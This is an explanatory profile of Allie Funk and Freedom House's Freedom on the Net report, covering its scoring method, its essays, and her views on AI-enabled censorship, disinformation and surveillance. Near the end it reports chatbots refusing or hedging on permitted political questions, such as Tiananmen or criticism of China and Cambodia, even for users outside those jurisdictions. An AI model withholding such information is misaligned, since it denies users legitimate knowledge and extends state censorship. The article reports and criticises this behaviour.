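# Allie Funk: career, Freedom on the Net and work on AI and digital repression

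## Who is Allie Funk, and what led her to Freedom House?

Allie Funk is a human rights researcher who studies digital repression, the use of technology by governments or their allies to censor, watch, manipulate or punish people. Until 2025 she was research director for technology and democracy at Freedom House, a US nonprofit that researches and advocates for democracy and human rights. In that role she ran *Freedom on the Net*, its annual report on internet freedom, which gives each country it covers a score out of 100. The 2023 edition focused on the repressive uses of artificial intelligence, which Funk has also written about in the press.

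### Education and first jobs

Funk has a bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science from the University of Louisville and a master's in human rights from the London School of Economics and Political Science, according to *Allie Funk*, her Freedom House staff biography. Just Security's *Allie Funk*, an older biography from her time as a senior research analyst, adds that she earned her master's with distinction.

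Before joining Freedom House, Funk worked at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, a US professional body that also lobbies on criminal justice policy. She worked on reforming US surveillance practices, protecting criminal defendants' constitutional right to a lawyer, and closing the detention facility at Guantanamo Bay, where the US military has held terrorism suspects for years without trial. For defense lawyers these issues are connected, because a client who suspects the government is listening cannot talk freely to a lawyer.

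She also worked with the foreign policy team of Human Rights First, a US advocacy group that presses the US government on human rights at home and abroad and gives legal help to refugees. The Just Security biography omits this job, but Tech Policy Press' later *Allie Funk* and Freedom House's biography include it. None of the three gives dates for her two degrees or two jobs, her job titles, or which job came first.

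The biographies also don't explain why she moved to Freedom House, but she continued to work on similar subjects there. Three of the early articles on Freedom House's list of her publications, from 2019 and January 2020, are about the US government's collection of data on travelers. One covers new visa requirements, another covers facial recognition at airports, and the third covers social media surveillance at the border.

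### When she joined

Allie Funk joined the *Freedom on the Net* team between the 2017 and 2018 editions, judging by the report's credits. Freedom House's *FOTN 2017 Acknowledgements* (2017) lists a research team of six that does not include her. *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) lists her as a research analyst on a team of four, with Mai Truong, Adrian Shahbaz and Jessica White. She may have started elsewhere in Freedom House earlier, since the credits cover only people who worked on this report and her biographies give no start date.

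By then, half of the 2017 team, including project director Sanja Kelly, no longer appeared in the staff credits. One of those who left, Rose Dlougatch, wrote the 2018 chapter on Australia as an independent researcher. Funk later became research director, and shared the editing and writing with several colleagues as she advanced.

### Freedom House and its internet index

Freedom House was founded in 1941. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026) describes it as an independent organization that began with support from both US parties and has historically received US government funding. Its flagship report, *Freedom in the World*, covers political rights and civil liberties each year. *Freedom on the Net* is a similar report on internet freedom, with its own questions and scores.

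At the launch of the 2026 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, Kian Vesteinsson, one of the report's main authors, explained how it works (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*). For each country, the researchers assess how easily people can get online, whether anyone censors what they find there, and how far the country protects or restricts rights such as free expression and privacy. Each edition covers twelve months, from June to May. The previous edition covered 72 countries, and the 2026 edition covers 38, with about 71% of the world's internet users.

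Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions in three groups, with nearly 100 subquestions to guide researchers. More points always mean a freer internet. The table shows the groups, with the United States' points in the 2025 edition as an example.

| Group | What it covers | Questions | Points available | United States, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacles to access | Infrastructure, prices, shutdowns, control of internet providers, independence of regulators | 5 | 25 | 20 |
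| Limits on content | Blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, manipulation of information, online organizing | 8 | 35 | 28 |
| Violations of user rights | Speech laws, arrests, surveillance, anonymity and encryption, violence, hacking | 8 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | | 21 | 100 | 73 |

Nine of the questions are worth six points each and together make up more than half of the total. They include whether the government shuts down connections, whether it blocks websites, whether it punishes people for what they do online, and whether its surveillance infringes on privacy. The question about the price of internet access is worth three points.

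A country's internet freedom score is the sum of its points. A score of 70 or more makes it Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free. The scale ran the other way through the 2018 edition, which was Funk's first. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018), 0 is the best score and 100 the worst, and a country with 30 or less counts as Free. Freedom House reversed the scale in 2019 to match *Freedom in the World*. Subtracting an old score from 100 converts it to the new scale, and the category boundaries stay the same.

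The questions are based on international human rights law, especially Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of opinion and expression. Under the methodology, a state may restrict some content as long as the restriction is necessary, proportionate, transparent and open to appeal. Scores also reflect what companies and other nonstate actors do, not only the government's actions. Several subquestions cover artificial intelligence, including whether state agencies use AI for online surveillance without proper oversight, and whether laws force generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, to restrict material that human rights standards protect.

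### How the United States got 73

Freedom House's *United States*, the country page for the 2025 edition, lists the score for each question. The United States received full marks for not restricting internet connections, for not blocking websites and for its constitutional protection of speech. It lost the most points on state surveillance, which Funk had worked on at the defense lawyers' association, scoring two out of six. It scored one out of three on hacking, where Freedom House records the Chinese state-backed break-in at major US telecommunications companies.

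The total was three points lower than the year before, and Freedom House gives a reason for each lost point:

- Regulators' independence fell from three points to two. Two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, had opened investigations that touched on constitutionally protected speech, and the Trump administration had tried to remove the trade commission's Democratic members.
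- Online organizing fell from six to five, because the administration's crackdown on certain views, particularly among noncitizens, had a chilling effect on digital activism.
- Penalties for online activity fell from five to four, after the authorities revoked the visas of a number of foreign nationals over nonviolent posts and detained them for one to two months.

The United States' total stayed at 73 in the 2026 edition. In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson (2026) writes that the restrictions behind the earlier fall had persisted, and describes new cases, including that of a Tennessee man whom police jailed for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The unchanged score means that, in the researchers' judgment, conditions were about as bad as the year before. The country is still rated Free, but Hendrix and Jahangir (2026)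 note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that it is four points from Partly Free, which it would reach at 69.

### Criticism of the method

An obvious objection to the index is that its scores rest on expert judgment, which matters when the margins are that thin. The published checklist has no formula for converting a number of detentions into points. Someone had to decide that the visa cases were worth one point out of six rather than two, and another careful person could have decided differently. Adding up the points requires a further judgment about how much each problem should count relative to the others. The United States loses one point because internet access is expensive for some people, and it lost one for locking people up over their posts, so the two count equally in the total.

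Freedom House describes a review process with several stages for editions before 2025. Staff invited at least one outside researcher or organization per country and trained them in the method. These contributors drafted a country report and proposed scores, then attended a regional meeting where participants criticized and adjusted each other's drafts against common coding guidelines. Staff then edited the reports and checked all the scores again to make sure they were comparable. In 2022, more than 80 analysts and advisers contributed, according to The Washington Times (2022).

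This is a reasonable defense against a single careless or lenient author, because a score that looks odd next to a neighboring country's will get questions. It does less about any bias the participants share. Outsiders also cannot always tell who made the first judgment. In the 2018 edition, the analysts for 23 of the 65 countries asked to remain anonymous, including those for China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Their safety is a good reason for anonymity, but it leaves readers least able to judge the source in some of the countries where independent information is hardest to get.

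The review has also become less extensive. Budget cuts led Freedom House to change the process for the 2025 edition, the last to credit Funk as research director. Staff did the research and reviewed the scores, consulting outside experts on the scores for a majority of countries. They also replaced the full country reports with summaries, which outside experts checked for only some countries. Hendrix and Jahangir report that the 2026 edition also relies on summaries by staff, with independent experts for only some countries. The argument from review is therefore stronger for most of the editions Funk worked on than for the latest ones.

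The other main objection is to the report's funding. For years the US government paid for a substantial part of *Freedom on the Net*, which grades the United States, its allies and its rivals. The State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor was a donor in both 2017 and 2018. So was Google, although one of the report's 21 questions is about how technology companies collect and share their users' data.

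Freedom House replies that it is editorially independent. The 2017 and 2018 acknowledgements call the content its "sole responsibility", and Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) state, "Our donors have no influence over the content of our publications." The same page gives a more concrete safeguard, that private donors based in the United States pay for all the research on the United States. By then the State Department's grant had ended, but the Dutch foreign ministry was still a donor. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2026) for the sister report, *Freedom in the World*, state that it used no government funds.

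The scores offer some evidence that Freedom House is independent, beyond its own statement that it is. If it favored its funders, the bias should appear in the US score, but Hendrix and Jahangir describe a substantial decline in the US standing over the years. The latest three-point drop is weaker evidence, because it came in the first edition after the State Department's grant ended. That timing could raise suspicion, though the events that Freedom House cites for the drop are public and easy to check. The US score would not reveal a subtler bias. Researchers who depended on American money might have judged the conduct of Washington's rivals a little more harshly than that of its friends. Testing for that would require comparing the scores, country by country, with those of an index that has different funders.

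## What did Funk do on Freedom on the Net, and with whom?

Freedom House hired Funk to cover Asia, and she did that for a few years before taking charge of the whole report. She described the change in an October 2022 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Allie Funk of Freedom House Assesses Global Internet Freedom*, and said she still had a soft spot for the region and thought that events there often foreshadow what happens elsewhere.

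### From analyst to research director

The 2018 credits list Funk as a research analyst. In October 2020, when the new edition came out, the Internet Society's *Pandemic Accelerates Loss of Internet Freedoms* quoted her as a senior research analyst. Her first promotion therefore came sometime in those two years, but the public record has no exact date for it.

Funk's second promotion, to research director for technology and democracy, came between March and October 2022. Funk was still a senior research analyst on March 8, when Funk and Baker (2022), in *Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Accelerates Its Drive Toward Cyber Sovereignty*, criticized the Kremlin for blocking foreign social media. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2022* (2022), the invitation to that year's launch event on October 18, lists her as research director.

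Adrian Shahbaz held the same title before her. He was research director in November 2019, when The Washington Times (2019) quoted him on that year's findings. By October 2020 he was director for technology and democracy, according to Axios' *COVID is worsening global internet freedom, report finds* (2020), and by the 2022 launch he was vice president for research and analysis. The timing suggests that Funk took over the technology work when he was promoted.

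### What leading the report involved

Much of Funk's job was coordination. For the 2024 edition, Freedom House credits ten staff members, with Funk first, and more than 95 outside researchers covering 72 countries. The researchers for 25 of those countries asked to remain anonymous, including those covering places that are not dictatorships, such as India, Ghana and Taiwan. Some of the country authors are organizations. iRights.Lab's *Freedom on the Net report* describes several years of work on the Germany chapter, and the credits for 2021, 2022 and 2024 each name a different pair of people from the organization.

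After the country reports came in and the team finalized the scores over the summer, staff looked for patterns across the countries and wrote the main essay, the signed analysis that opens each edition. They also wrote recommendations for governments and companies. For the essay, they did their own research, interviewed people and held a roundtable with outside experts. In 2024, five editors worked on the text, and eight senior colleagues, including Shahbaz, commented on the summary of findings.

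Alexandria Walden, whom the invitation to the 2022 launch lists as Google's global head of human rights, was a guest at the 2024 roundtable. There is good reason to consult a company that runs so much of the internet for a report on internet freedom, but Google was also a donor to both editions.

Funk told Democracy Paradox that different parts of the report are for different readers. A technology company considering entering a country can use the country report to find out how the law treats encryption and which other laws the authorities could use against it. Campaigners can use the same report to argue against a particular bill. The main essay covers problems that cross borders, such as the spread of Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine to Latin America and Africa.

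The podcast's host, who admired the report, complained that its recommendations were often very abstract. Funk was more specific in a November 2024 interview with the US radio program Marketplace, *Internet freedom takes a hit during global elections, report finds* (2024). She asked governments not to block whole platforms, even those with terrible content. She also wanted companies to restore the tools that outside researchers had used to study them. For example, Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow activity on Facebook and Instagram, and X had started charging high prices for access to its data.

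Funk continued to do some country work while heading the project. She oversaw the analysis of the United States in 2022, according to The Washington Times, and Claire Park, an independent researcher, wrote the country report. The US score rose by one point that year, its first gain in six years. Funk said it rose because the researchers had not seen a repeat of the surveillance and online harassment that organizers of Black Lives Matter protests faced in 2020. She also noted that Congress had still not passed a federal privacy law or reformed government surveillance.

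### Her main colleagues

Shahbaz worked with Funk the longest. He joined Freedom House in 2013 after research jobs at the United Nations, the European Parliament and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to Aspen Institute Romania's page *Adrian Shahbaz*. Like Funk, he has a master's degree from the London School of Economics. He founded Election Watch for the Digital Age, a Freedom House project that tracks the risk of censorship, disinformation and violence before national elections. Funk later led the project, according to her Tech Policy Press biography. Freedom House's current staff list, *Our Experts*, still lists Shahbaz as vice president for research and analysis.

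Kian Vesteinsson came to Freedom House from Human Rights Watch, where he was a senior law and technology policy officer and worked mainly on surveillance in the United States. Before that, he worked on government surveillance, police technology and digital privacy at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, according to Freedom House's *Kian Vesteinsson*. Funk had also worked there, but neither biography gives dates, so it is unclear whether they overlapped. Vesteinsson first covered Asia and sub-Saharan Africa for Freedom on the Net. The 2021 credits list him as a research analyst, and the 2022 credits list him as a senior research analyst.

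Funk and Vesteinsson also wrote for the press together. In July 2022, Twitter sued the Indian government after more than a year of disputes over new censorship rules (Carpenter, 2022, *Twitter upped the stakes of a free speech fight with India*). Eleven days later, the Los Angeles Times ran Funk and Vesteinsson's article on what the case could mean for free expression around the world.

Grant Baker wrote about Lebanon for the report as an outside contributor before he joined the staff. According to Just Security's *Grant Baker*, he was research manager at SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, where he also led a six-organization project to catalogue internet laws and court cases in poorer countries. At Freedom House he covered Europe and Eurasia. He was a research associate in 2021 and a research analyst by the 2022 edition.

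Jennifer Brody is deputy director of policy and advocacy for technology and democracy, so her job is to get governments and companies to act on the researchers' findings. She is credited in the 2023 and 2024 editions, and she and Funk co-wrote two articles about the rules for moving data across borders.

### The main essays from 2019 to 2024

A recurring theme in the essays Funk co-authored is that governments need to regulate technology companies, but a law that gives a government power over platforms also helps it censor and spy on their users.

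In the first of them, *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019), Shahbaz and Funk argue that social media had turned from a liberating technology into a tool for surveillance and election manipulation. Political leaders had hired people to covertly shape opinion online in 38 of the 65 countries studied, and authorities had arrested users for political, social or religious speech in 47. Both figures were records. Shahbaz and Funk put much of the blame on Russia and China, and much on the United States as well, because the biggest platforms are American and the US government had left them largely unregulated. They wanted the government to lead an effort to regulate the platforms fairly.

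They did not see the problem as mainly foreign interference. Domestic actors interfered online in 26 of the 30 countries that held elections or referendums in the period, according to Freedom House's full report, *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019). The most common method was manipulating what people read, for example with paid commentators, automated accounts or invented news. Others were cutting off websites or connections and prosecuting critics.

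The coronavirus was the main subject of the next edition. In *The Pandemic's Digital Shadow*, Shahbaz and Funk (2020) describe how governments used the pandemic to justify censorship and new forms of surveillance. They also describe a race toward "cyber sovereignty", in which each government makes its own rules for the internet and restricts the flow of information across its borders. A record 22 of the 65 countries covered had deliberately disrupted internet connections. Shahbaz and Funk acknowledge that Ukraine's score rose by five points partly because Freedom House had stopped counting the occupied areas in the east.

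By 2021 many governments were regulating technology companies, as the 2019 essay had urged, but often in ways it had not called for. In *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech*, Shahbaz and Funk (2021) found that 48 of 70 governments had taken legal or administrative action against these companies. Some were dealing with real problems such as online harassment or the misuse of data, but many of the new laws forced companies to censor too broadly or to collect data for the state. Officials had arrested or convicted people for online speech in 56 countries. Myanmar's score fell by 14 points after a military coup, the largest drop the report had ever recorded.

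Funk responded by asking for better regulation. In the Freedom House press release for that edition, she said the hands-off approach had helped some kinds of innovation but had also given authoritarians room to manipulate people. In the Los Angeles Times, Shahbaz and Funk (2021) conceded that regulation "is not a panacea" but called for privacy laws that limit government surveillance and protect encryption.

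After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union ordered its member states to block the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Funk told Democracy Paradox that the two sites spread false and inflammatory material, and that human rights law allows limits on speech during armed conflict. But she thought the ban was too broad, because it had no clear end date and little oversight, and telecommunications companies were unsure how to apply it. She also worried that the EU would find it harder to criticize India or China for blocking websites. She was more positive about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, because it focuses on transparency and how companies handle risks. But she told Marketplace that it also lets member states order the removal of speech that is illegal under national law, which a government like Hungary's could use against its critics.

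In *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet*, Shahbaz, Funk and Vesteinsson (2022) extend the argument to the breakup of the global internet. Authorities in 47 of 70 countries had limited users' access to information sources abroad. They also attribute the breakup to central state control of internet infrastructure and barriers to moving users' data across borders, and they hold democracies partly responsible. Of the 35 countries in the report that had taken part in the US-hosted Summit for Democracy, 13 had lower internet freedom scores than the year before.

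The 2022 edition nearly ended the report's long run of global declines. Scores fell in 28 countries and rose in 26, the most improvements since the project began. Funk recalled thinking at one point that summer that the team would be able to report the first global improvement, but they were "two countries short." The global result depends on how many countries moved in each direction, regardless of how far, so a one-point gain in the United States offset a seven-point fall in Russia. Myanmar lost another five points, while The Gambia, one of the year's most improved countries, gained three. The near tie therefore probably made the year look better than it was.

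Funk gave two explanations for the improvements. She said some countries had become about as good or as bad as they were going to get. She also credited years of campaigning, especially against internet shutdowns, which fewer countries had imposed that year. Her example was Iraq, where the government shut off the internet during one election but kept it on during the next, after civil society groups asked it to. This fits her account, but one election is not enough to show that the campaigners changed the government's mind.

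The 2023 essay, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, focused on AI. In *The Struggle for Trust Online*, Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024) examined how governments control what voters can see, in a year when many countries held elections. Of the 41 countries that held or prepared for national elections, 25 blocked websites, restricted social media or cut off connections. In at least 21, progovernment commentators manipulated information online. People suffered physical attacks over their online activities in a record 43 of the report's 72 countries. Myanmar tied with China for the worst score.

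Funk and her co-authors also looked for governments that had handled false information well. One example was South Africa, where voters could report posts to the election commission. The commission reviewed them with a civil society group and passed the worst to the platforms, which decided whether the posts broke their rules. Funk liked this because the government did not order removals. She also praised a volunteer-run fact-checking service in Taiwan, which she thought people trusted because the public could take part.

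The table lists the authors of each essay in their published order.

| Edition | Main essay | Authors | Countries covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | The Crisis of Social Media | Shahbaz and Funk | 65 |
| 2020 | The Pandemic's Digital Shadow | Shahbaz and Funk | 65 |
| 2021 | The Global Drive to Control Big Tech | Shahbaz and Funk | 70 |
| 2022 | Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet | Shahbaz, Funk and Vesteinsson | 70 |
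| 2023 | The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence | Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson | 70 |
| 2024 | The Struggle for Trust Online | Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker | 72 |

Funk became the first-listed author in 2023. The 2022 essay lists Shahbaz first, although Funk was already research director when it came out. The credits don't show who wrote which part, so each essay's arguments belong to everyone credited on it. Vesteinsson and Baker wrote the 2025 essay without her.

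### Special reports on the pandemic and data

Funk's Freedom House profile lists three other reports. Two came out with the 2020 edition and cover the pandemic in more detail. Funk had been writing about it since March of that year, when she and her colleague Isabel Linzer warned in the Washington Post that the virus could set back freedom around the world.

In *Information Isolation*, Shahbaz and Funk argue that censorship is especially dangerous in a pandemic because people need information to protect their health. Governments still blocked legitimate websites, ordered the removal of content they disliked and, in the worst cases, shut off the internet. The 2020 main essay reports that police in Kyrgyzstan detained people for allegedly spreading false news about the virus and forced some to apologize in public. It also reports that when the pandemic arrived, about 1.4 million people in two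 states of Myanmar had been almost continuously without internet access since the government began a blackout in June 2019.

The companion report, *False Panacea*, is about surveillance. Axios reported that governments in at least 30 countries were using the pandemic to conduct mass surveillance with telecommunications providers and other companies. CNN (2020) gave two of the report's examples: China had dozens of health apps whose data the authorities could easily access, and Singapore required migrant workers, who already faced discrimination, to use tracking apps.

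Contact tracing helps contain a virus, but the report criticized the haste and lack of accountability with which governments were introducing some of these tools. More broadly, Shahbaz and Funk both warned that measures adopted in a crisis tend to outlast it, and Shahbaz compared the moment to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. The report was written in the first year of the pandemic, too early to test that prediction, but it showed how few safeguards were in place if the prediction turned out to be right.

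The third report, *User Privacy or Cyber Sovereignty*, examines how data localization affects human rights. Localization laws require companies to store users' data on servers inside the country. Shahbaz and Funk argue in their 2020 and 2021 essays that this often makes surveillance easier, because local police can then get the data. Governments can still present the laws as a way to protect privacy.

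They use Hong Kong to explain how this could work. After Beijing imposed a harsh national security law there in 2020, US technology companies announced that they would stop sharing data with the local police. Refusing would be much harder if the authorities required the companies to keep the data in Hong Kong, because the authorities could enforce the rule with large fines, blocking or the arrest of company representatives. Localization also makes it harder for companies to offer secure services across borders.

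A serious argument for storing data domestically is that data stored abroad is exposed to foreign governments. The EU's highest court struck down a major data-sharing agreement with the United States because American national security programs violated Europeans' privacy. Shahbaz and Funk accept that some restrictions are meant to curb repression, but they answer that even these lend legitimacy to the idea of a separate national internet, which only autocratic governments used to promote. That is a fair point about precedent, but it does little to address Europeans' worries about American surveillance. Their case is strongest in countries where people have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign one.

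Funk kept working on the issue after she became research director. In November 2023 she and Brody criticized a reversal in US trade policy as a threat to the open internet, and in March 2024 they wrote about how data localization harms human rights around the world.

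## What has Funk argued about AI and repression?

Funk argues that AI makes older forms of repression cheaper and more effective. She made this argument with Shahbaz and Vesteinsson in *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, the main essay of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023*. Governments were paying people to post propaganda, ordering platforms to delete criticism and watching dissidents online long before chatbots became popular. According to the essay, AI has increased the "scale, speed, and efficiency" of these practices.

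The essay covers June 2022 to May 2023, so its examples involve much weaker AI than people use today. Funk and her co-authors write that existential risks from future AI should not overshadow the harm AI is already doing to internet freedom, but they don't say how serious they think those risks are.

Most of the repression that Freedom House counted that year did not depend on AI:

| Tactic | Countries, out of 70 |
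| --- | --- |
| Arrests or other legal penalties for online speech | 55 |
| Progovernment commentators manipulating online discussions | 47 |
| Forced removal of content | 45 |
| Blocked websites | 41 |
| Blocked social media or messaging platforms | 22 |
| Laws that require or encourage automated removal of content | 22 |
| Restricted internet connections | 16 |
| Generative AI used to distort political or social issues | 16 |

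Funk made the same point when she spoke to Hendrix (2023) for *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression*. She said AI was not replacing conventional censorship, partly because it can fail just when a government needs it most. Citing Iran and China, she said even sophisticated filters cannot keep up with the volume of dissent during mass protests. Iran's authorities eventually cut off internet service. She warned against focusing only on AI.

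### Automated censorship

A government can automate censorship without building its own AI. It bans a category of speech, gives platforms a day or two to remove any post that officials report, and threatens to block platforms that miss the deadline. People cannot review so many posts in time, so the companies use machine learning to find and delete them. Laws in at least 22 countries required automated removal or pushed companies toward it with tight deadlines.

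India's rules require large platforms to use automated tools against broad categories of content, such as speech that could undermine public order or decency, and against anything officials have already ordered removed. In early 2023 the government told YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about communal violence in the state of Gujarat while Narendra Modi, now prime minister, was its chief minister. The rules then required the platforms to scan for other posts sharing the film, so one order could lead to the removal of copies no official had seen.

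In Vietnam, a regulation from August 2022 lets the Ministry of Public Security block platforms that fail to remove "toxic" content within a day of being notified. Officials later explicitly told companies to use AI to remove such content.

Funk and her co-authors add that automation hides the government's part in the censorship. Undemocratic leaders must weigh the benefit of controlling the internet against the public anger it causes, and people may be less angry when a post quietly disappears than when the government blocks a whole website. That is plausible, but counting laws cannot confirm it or measure how much legitimate speech the software removed. Some of the laws may do little in practice. Nigeria introduced a 48-hour removal deadline in October 2022, but Freedom House could not tell how far the authorities had enforced it since the February 2023 presidential election.

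Funk wanted platforms to keep using automated moderation. She told Hendrix that it can spare human moderators some graphic and traumatizing material, and that platforms need it to detect influence operations. But she and her co-authors objected to automation without safeguards, especially because the software can make mistakes with slang and with languages other than English.

### Disinformation

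Governments already had networks of people to spread propaganda, and Funk expected generative AI to give those networks more material. At least 47 governments deployed commentators to manipulate online discussions, twice as many as a decade earlier. Some hired public relations firms or social media influencers. In Kyrgyzstan, political parties hired bloggers and high school students, and one group reportedly paid $350,000 for a network of automated accounts that used AI to create 150 fake profiles a day.

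"We're concerned that generative AI lowers the barrier of entry into the disinformation space," Funk said in a television interview, according to Salve Regina University's *Allie Funk on the intersection of democracy and the rise of AI technology*. She worried that a government that once needed writers, actors and a studio to produce disinformation could now buy it more cheaply from an ordinary software company.

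Venezuelan state media did this in early 2023, when they shared videos of news anchors from a nonexistent international English-language channel praising the government. The anchors were avatars from Synthesia, a British company whose software has many innocent uses, such as staff training videos.

Freedom House found that people had used generative AI to distort political or social issues in at least 16 countries. The real number was probably higher, because researchers often cannot tell whether a text or image is AI-generated. But the figure also includes cases that are not government repression. In Pakistan, Imran Khan, a former prime minister in conflict with the military, shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police. In the United States, accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis shared AI-generated content to undermine each other.

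The figure also measures use, and the essay has less evidence that the material changed anyone's mind. In one of its examples, the research firm Graphika linked Synthesia's software to videos from another invented news station, which spread Chinese propaganda to Americans. The videos were poor quality and did not reach many people, which suggests they had little influence.

Funk told Hendrix that she expected the problem to get "a lot worse in the coming years". The next year was a good test of that prediction because, according to Marketplace, about half of the world's population was voting in national elections. The 2024 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, which Funk co-authored, focused on those elections, and its main figures again covered older tactics such as blocked websites and progovernment commentators.

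In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI in the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their conclusion counts against the more alarming passages of the 2023 essay, including its forecast that the dangers of AI-assisted disinformation would "skyrocket". It does not refute Funk's point about cost, since a tactic can become cheap and common without swinging elections.

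Funk's former colleagues found that the political use of AI-generated content was becoming more common. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), Vesteinsson and Baker describe a network of automated accounts in Ghana that promoted the governing party before the December 2024 presidential election. OpenAI disclosed that the accounts' messages were written with ChatGPT. When tensions rose between India and Pakistan in April 2025, government-linked influencers on both sides posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content, which Vesteinsson and Baker say drowned out reliable news.

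AI has also improved a great deal since 2024, so those elections are a poor guide to how well such campaigns would work now.

Fake content can do harm without persuading voters. Most sexual deepfakes made without consent target women, often to damage their reputations and drive them out of public life. As early as 2018, an online campaign used manipulated pornographic videos against Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who criticizes the government. Such a video can frighten or humiliate someone into silence even if every viewer knows it is fake. I think this is the essay's best example of AI as a tool of repression, but the essay treats it as one consequence among several.

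Funk and her co-authors also discuss the "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get when the public knows fakes are common. In April 2023, a politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu claimed that leaked recordings of him criticizing his colleagues were machine-generated. Independent researchers found that at least one was authentic.

### Surveillance

Funk told Hendrix that AI had been making digital repression worse for many years, especially through surveillance, but that the 2023 edition did not focus on this. Its key findings include country counts for AI's role in censorship and disinformation, but not in surveillance.

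The essay explains how such surveillance works. Software searches social media for signs of dissent, and facial recognition matches protesters' faces against large databases so that the police can find them later. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before searching their communications, but these systems search everyone's. People who know about these systems may censor themselves, which would let the government suppress dissent without arresting anyone.

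One of the worst cases in the same edition did not require AI. Myanmar's army and its informants used groups on the messaging app Telegram to share information about people who supported the resistance online. The authorities could then identify and detain these people, some of whom disappeared.

The 2025 edition gives a more specific example of AI investment. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States. US officials had scrutinized G42, the company at the forefront of the Emirati AI industry, over apparent ties to Emirati and Chinese surveillance and spyware companies, and the Emirati government has a long record of spying on human rights defenders. Vesteinsson and Baker infer that the investment "may" make surveillance more effective. The worry is reasonable given that record, but they don't document a case of the government using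 the new systems for surveillance.

### What chatbots may say

Funk and her co-authors argued that chatbots could also help people get around censorship. ChatGPT and Google's Bard were trained on text from the global internet, including information that authoritarian governments suppress at home. Someone living under such a government could ask a chatbot about a subject that local search engines block.

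China's government moved quickly to prevent this. In February 2023, regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese app store to comply with local rules.

The government also requires Chinese chatbots to promote "core socialist values" and companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, as the Communist Party defines those words. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* reports that Ernie, the search company Baidu's chatbot, refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, where the army killed thousands of people during the 1989 protests.

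In an October 2023 article for WIRED, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson described two ways propaganda can get into chatbots' answers, through state rules like China's and through training data. A chatbot learns from what people have published, so if a government has deleted criticism of itself and filled the internet with praise, the chatbot learns mostly from the praise. This can happen without any official giving the developer an order, even if the developer is in another country.

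In 2023 the evidence for this was thin, and the main essay refers only to "early research". The evidence has since become much stronger. Waight and Yang (2026), writing in Nature, use the case of Chinese state-coordinated media to show that institutions can influence AI systems they do not regulate by shaping what goes into them. Fortune (2026) describes an audit with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Four American models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favorably in the country's main language than in English. This correlation could partly reflect other differences between languages, but it is what one would expect if Funk and her co-authors are right.

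There is also good evidence for the effect of state rules. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen, the same questions in Chinese. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official line, even though the testers had set their accounts' location to New York.

American chatbots can be cautious about foreign governments too. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, gave 10 commercial models tasks such as writing a critical pamphlet or a limerick, or giving reasons to join a protest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were much more willing to criticize the authorities in places like Japan, Chile and the United Kingdom than in China or Cambodia, where the law restricts such criticism. The requests came from a user in Australia, where Chinese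 and Cambodian speech laws don't apply. The board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". The test measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether their training data or the companies' caution caused the difference.

It is less clear how much a slanted chatbot changes what people believe, because these tests examined chatbots' answers, not their effect on readers. But censorship can work even if the chatbot persuades nobody, because it can keep people from learning about an event the government wants hidden. Someone in China who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets a refusal may have no other source.

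By 2025, more governments were funding their own AI. Vesteinsson and Baker describe a push for "AI sovereignty", the idea that a government should keep significant control over the AI systems, data and computing infrastructure its country uses. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost access to the global internet. Russia and Belarus planned to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", which they also cite to justify blocking foreign websites.

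Vesteinsson and Baker accept that a country may have good reasons for such projects, such as protecting sensitive data or having models that work well in its own languages. India, for example, announced research into open-source models that can handle its many languages. But it is difficult to tell local culture from state censorship. Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and its science agency released a model that it had trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Vesteinsson and Baker call this a clear risk, but don't report that the Thai model censors anything.

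### Regulation

Funk wanted governments to regulate AI early. She told Hendrix that people had taken years to start discussing internet regulation but called for rules on generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release. She took this as a sign that they had learned from their experience with social media.

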